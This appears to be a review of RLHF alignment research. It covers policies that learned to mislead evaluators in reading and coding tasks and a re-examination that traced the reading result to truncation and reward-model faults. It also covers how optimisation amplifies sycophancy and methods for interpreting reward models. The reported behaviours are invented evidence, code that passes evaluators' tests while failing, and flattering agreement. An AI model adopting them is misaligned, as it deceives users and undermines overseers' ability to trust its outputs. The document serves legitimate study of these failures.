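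Before training, the reading policy's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards they were more consistent, and their invented statistics and selective quotations looked more relevant. The trained programming policy wrote tangled code with fewer helper functions, so evaluators relied more on running tests. Wrong programs often passed every test the evaluators tried. One such program passed only 26.8% of the official tests. The original policy's program for the same problem passed 58.3% but failed the evaluator's first test. Wen, Zhong and colleagues also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It did little better than guessing on these programs, although an earlier version had reached an AUC of 0.993 on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code.

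As a control, they trained policies on correctness itself. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell, and false approvals increased much less. This suggests that the reward caused the problem, rather than PPO itself.

### The re-examination

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, planned to build on this work and first reran the published code for the reading task with the general reward. As in the original training result, the reward rose and correctness fell slightly. But each of their trained policies gave a single letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The starting policy released with the original paper already answered B in 88.5% of cases.

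They traced this to two faults. First, the code cut each passage to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average passage length, before showing it to the policy. GPT-4o judged that about 86 to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. A policy that got every answerable question right and guessed the rest would score only about 56%, and the original policy started at about 52%. Second, the reward models were not given the passage. They scored the question, the options, the answer and the argument, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it.

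Chandna and colleagues then gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model. This required a model that could read longer texts, Llama-3.1-8B. They also had the policy reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's instructions. The result reversed:

| | Correctness before training | Correctness after training |
|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | about 52% | about 50% |
| With the faults fixed | 49% | 72% |

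To separate the causes, they kept the new model and instructions but brought back the cut passages and the reward model without access to them. Correctness stayed close to chance, so access to the passage made most of the difference to what the policy learned. However, correctness no longer fell as the reward rose, so reward hacking, as they defined it, disappeared with both faults still in place. This weakens their claim that the two faults were entirely responsible for the hacking. The new model or instructions must have contributed, but they did not test which. Their definition is also narrow, since it excludes a policy that keeps guessing while its arguments grow more persuasive.

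Wen, Zhong and colleagues defended their design, according to Chandna and colleagues, by saying that the reward models' flaws were intentional, because people with limited time cannot check every answer against a long text either. They also replied that truncation is common in popular training software, that they had never prompted the policies to deceive people or explicitly rewarded them for it, and that intention is a matter of degree.

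The comparison with hurried people is only partly convincing, because the evaluators in the experiment had the passage on screen, while the reward model had no access to it. In the earlier study that supplied the human evaluations, judges could not read the whole text but had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations. Chandna and colleagues also object that the paper never mentions these restrictions. Its appendix lists the reward model's inputs without the passage, but it also omits the passage from the policy's inputs, so readers could hardly have noticed that the reward model lacked it.

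The re-examination left much of the original experiment untested. It included no human evaluators, so nobody has measured whether the repaired policy misleads people less. It also did not retrain the programming policy or a policy on the task-specific reward, although that reward model had the same blind spot. In the programming experiment, the code cut off 30 to 35% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result.

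The original measurements still show that real evaluators approved more wrong outputs from these particular policies, but they are much weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such policies, at least for reading. The programming result has held up better, but its reward was a deliberately simple imitation of how people check code. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute the general risk, and they note that deployed systems have learned to mislead people, though from users' feedback rather than hired annotators' labels.

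### When a taste for agreement grows

Sycophancy, the habit of endorsing a user's belief even when it is false, is another trait that labels can pass on. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when optimisation makes it more common. Take a prompt that contains a false belief, and let p be the share of the starting policy's answers that endorse it. Let m₁ be the average of e^(r(x, y)/β) over the endorsing answers and m₀ the same average over the correcting ones. By the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty, the share of endorsing answers after training is

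p · m₁ / (p · m₁ + (1 − p) · m₀)

This is higher than p exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. If the penalty is strong, the condition reduces to comparing average rewards, and sycophancy grows if endorsing answers have the higher average.

For each pair of one endorsing and one correcting answer, let P be the probability that labellers prefer the endorsing one. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and the reward model has learned them exactly, the log odds, log(P / (1 − P)), equal the endorsing answer's reward minus the correcting answer's. B, the average of the log odds over all such pairs, is therefore the average reward of endorsing answers minus that of correcting answers.

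B can be negative even when labellers prefer endorsement in most comparisons, because a few strong preferences for correction can outweigh many weak preferences for endorsement. Suppose that 90% of endorsing answers are polite and are preferred to a correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% endorse something absurd and are preferred only 1% of the time. Labellers then prefer the endorsing answer in 54% of comparisons. But the log odds are 0.41 for the polite answers and −4.60 for the absurd ones, which average to −0.09, so the reward model scores endorsement slightly below correction on average.

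In this example, the direction of the change depends on how the policy is optimised. If half of the starting policy's answers endorse the belief, the results are:

| Optimisation | Share of endorsing answers |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| KL penalty with β = 100 | 49.98% |
| KL penalty with β = 1 | 57% |
| Best-of-two | 70% |

Only the strongest penalty reduces sycophancy, and only slightly. With a weaker one, the policy drops the absurd answers and writes polite endorsements more often, because they score above corrections. Best-of-n is unaffected by how badly an answer loses. Shapira and colleagues prove that B can be negative even when labellers prefer endorsement in nearly every comparison. For a preference rate of 90%, however, their construction requires rare answers that win fewer than about one comparison in 10¹⁹, which no real set of labels could establish. Labels that strongly favour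 agreement are therefore still a bad sign, though not a conclusive one.

Real preferences do not fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly. If the actual and modelled probabilities for these pairs all lie between δ and 1 − δ and differ by ε on average, the gap in average reward is at least

B − ε / (δ(1 − δ))

If probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the average error is two points, the formula guarantees that endorsement scores higher only when B exceeds 0.22. A steady preference of about 56% would be enough.

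To see how common such gaps are, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's reply. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers after being told to agree with the user and 64 after being told to correct the user. Three public reward models, with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored them. On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward. As n grew, best-of-n sampling made a separate policy more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the rest, as the theory predicts.

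The 30 to 40% figure may overstate labellers' preference for agreement. The two sets of instructions also produced different styles, so the reward models may have been responding to an encouraging tone. One of the prompt templates has the user suggest the correct answer, and preferring agreement there would not be a mistake. One of the three reward models, Beaver-7B, matched only 46% of the cleaned labels in Liu and colleagues' study of HH-RLHF, so some of its choices may simply be errors.

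Shapira and colleagues suspect, but do not test, that the problem is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because a judge who shares the mistaken belief will prefer an answer that confirms it. Chatbot Arena collects its votes this way. They derive a remedy that subtracts β · log(m₁/m₀) from the reward of every endorsing answer whenever that quantity is positive. In the example with β = 1, the deduction is 0.30 and sycophancy stays at its starting level. Among policies no more sycophantic than the starting one, the resulting policy is the closest in KL divergence to the one ordinary training would have produced. The remedy needs a reliable detector of agreement, and a policy could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

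### Searching for the rules a reward model follows

A developer can also ask what a reward model has learned instead of how often it agrees with people. At OpenAI, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, describe a search for a written rubric that reproduces a reward model's choices. It repeats four steps:

1. A language model writes candidate rubrics, each a list of criteria with a scoring scheme.
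2. A second language model, the judge, uses each rubric to compare pairs of outputs. The rubric scores well if the judge's preference probabilities are close to the reward model's, as measured by KL divergence.
3. Reinforcement learning makes the first model more likely to write high-scoring rubrics.
4. A summary of what worked and what failed goes into the first model's next prompt.

They applied this to two reward models for chat. One had learned from a general population similar to ChatGPT's users, and the other from experts who knew OpenAI's policies. A top-scoring rubric for the general population put relevance and concrete results ahead of accuracy, and described usable content as highly valued "even if minor inaccuracies". It also favoured accepting the user's premise and using a confident, affirming tone. The experts' rubric favoured exact compliance with instructions and short refusals,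 and penalised invented details and claims to have done things the model had not done. The two groups also saw different prompts and outputs, so taste alone does not explain the contrast.

A third reward model was trained on people's aesthetic choices to compare web pages with the same content but different designs. Its rubric gave most weight to content, layout and typography, and less to whether the page worked. In one example, it rated the better-looking page higher even though that page had broken buttons. Human labels would not have exposed this weakness if the labelers had judged only by appearance.

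On the general population's data, rubrics trained to match the reward model were about 76% accurate on new pairs, compared with about 64% for rubrics trained on the users' own choices. Sodhi and colleagues think the reward model smooths out noise in the labels, which would make it easier to describe. Smoothing removes random mistakes but leaves systematic ones, so it does not bring the reward model closer to what users want.

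An accuracy of 76% also leaves about a quarter of the reward model's choices unexplained, and a harmful bias could affect some of them. How much the rubric reveals depends on the judge that applies it. If the judge already favours confident answers, the search may not add that preference to the rubric. Sodhi and colleagues have not shown that removing an unwanted criterion from a rubric and training on the edited version would give a better policy.

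### Measuring the effect of each feature

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, used regression to estimate how much a reward model pays for particular features of a text. They studied a small public reward model from OpenAssistant, with 435 million parameters, before and after its training data included HH-RLHF. GPT-4 labelled both texts in each of the dataset's 160,800 pairs for 19 features. Two were the intended ones, helpfulness and harmlessness. The other 17, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, were features that the reward model might have picked up by accident. They then fitted

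reward = (constant for the pair) + (sum of the coefficients of the features present) + error

A coefficient estimates how many points a feature adds when the other listed features stay the same. Revel and colleagues call it the feature imprint. The constant accounts for whatever the two texts share, especially the prompt.

The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09, on a scale where rewards after training ran from −8.5 to 6.2. The imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Training therefore moved the reward model towards the intended features, but eloquent text still earned extra reward.

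Agreement with the human labels rose from 57% to 74%. The change looks less tidy when the pairs are divided by what happened to them:

| Reward model's choice | Share of pairs | GPT-4's agreement with the human label |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the label before and after | 48% | 86% |
| Matched only after | 26% | 74% |
| Matched only before | 8% | 47% |
| Never matched | 18% | 34% |

On 8% of pairs, the reward model matched the label before training on the labels but not after. Where the reward model never matched the label, GPT-4 usually disagreed with the label too. Many of the 26% of pairs counted against the reward model may therefore be mistakes by the labellers, which would fit the large number of labels GPT-4 reversed in Liu and colleagues' study. But the two models may share a bias from similar training text, in which case their agreement is weak evidence of what people intended. GPT-4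 found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness in 73% of pairs, so many labels may record a choice between nearly equal responses.

Regression coefficients can mislead when a feature left out of the regression is correlated with one included, so Revel and colleagues also changed the texts directly. A language model rewrote the style of 1% of the pairs while trying to preserve their meaning, and agreement with the labels fell from 74% to 71%. Of the features they examined, only sentiment had a statistically significant effect. The odds that the reward model would switch to the wrong text rose by 13% when the preferred text became less positive and by 12% when the rejected text became more positive. These effects are small, but a policy in training can adopt a cheerful tone in every answer.

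The feature labels are uncertain because some changed when a different language model assigned them. The method also finds only features that someone has listed and that the labelling model can detect. Adding "fabricated evidence" to the list would have exposed the invented statistics in the reading experiment only if the labelling model had also been given the passage.
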